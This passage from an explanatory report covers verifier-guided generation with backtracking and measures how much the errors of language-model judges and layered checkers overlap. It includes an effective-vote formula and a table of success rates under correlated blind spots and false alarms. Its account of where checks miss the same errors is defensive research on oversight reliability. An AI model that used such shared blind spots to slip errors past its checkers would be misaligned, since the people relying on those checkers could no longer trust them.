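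Rohatgi and colleagues proved that VGB's finished outputs come as close as desired to the correct distribution if every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final check is exact. The number of moves per attempt grows with the square of the sequence's length, whereas repeatedly generating complete outputs and rejecting the bad ones can take exponentially long. The growth is quadratic because, with a perfectly accurate verifier, VGB moves backward as often as forward and so takes a random walk to the end. An attempt may also stop before the end, and the repeats raise the total to roughly the cube of the length, although a modification brings it back to the square. If the scores are accurate only on average and the final check is also imperfect, VGB is guaranteed only to give most good outputs a reasonable share of their proper probability.

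The experiments were small. With a verifier trained on the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than forward-only selection did, and its advantage grew with length. Another test used a small language model trained from scratch to imitate bracket sequences in which 80% of the brackets were square. The model then had to complete sequences that began with only round brackets. On this out-of-distribution task, no setting of the forward-only methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

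With Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small 2024 language model trained to predict text, VGB generated Python test cases whose lengths were closer to the correct distribution (an error of 70 against 92), but it did no better on two other measures. Most of these gains required more computation. None of the experiments involved an agent acting in an environment. Such an agent would need something like AgentRewind's checkpoints to step back, while a text generator can simply erase a letter.

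### Two layers with the same blind spot

Adding a second checker should help most when it catches errors the first one misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language-model judges overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide as much information as

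k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. For nine judges this gives 2.2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Shared difficulty explained little of the gap. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found a similar overlap in errors when the judges had to pick the better of two responses.

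Choosing judges from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Using one checker repeatedly has the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula above, those eight verdicts are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Retrying therefore gives a checker several chances to repeat the same false acceptance, in addition to the ceiling described in the previous section.

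In the running example, one checker misses 20% of errors. Two such checkers would both miss 4% of errors if they were independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, they both miss 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.4%, so the second checker catches only about half of the errors that the first one misses. The table gives success over 100 steps, assuming that false alarms are as correlated as misses and that one repair attempt follows each alarm.

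| Repair starts when | Independent checkers | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either checker objects, no false alarms | 87.3% | 82.4% | 75.5% |
| Either checker objects, 5% false alarms each | 33.0% | 37.7% | 45.9% |
| Both checkers object, 5% false alarms each | 63.8% | 55.9% | 45.9% |

When checkers raise false alarms, letting either of two independent checkers start a repair does worse than using no checker, which gives 36.6%. Adding the second checker catches more errors but also triggers repairs on more correct steps. Requiring both checkers to flag a step before repairing it works better here, even though it catches fewer errors, and it works best when the checkers are independent. Letting either checker start a repair would compare more favorably if missed errors did more harm or if repairs rarely spoiled correct steps.

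Adding weaker but different judges can provide more independent information. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six leading models with five open-weight ones, the panel's effective number of votes on one benchmark rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel didn't always produce the most accurate majority vote, because the added judges made more errors.

Layers that draw on different information, such as a judge that reads the transcript and a gate that reads the database, are more likely to fail on different steps. But the correlations above are all between language models or between repeated verdicts from one checker, so the independence of a gate and a judge has not yet been measured.
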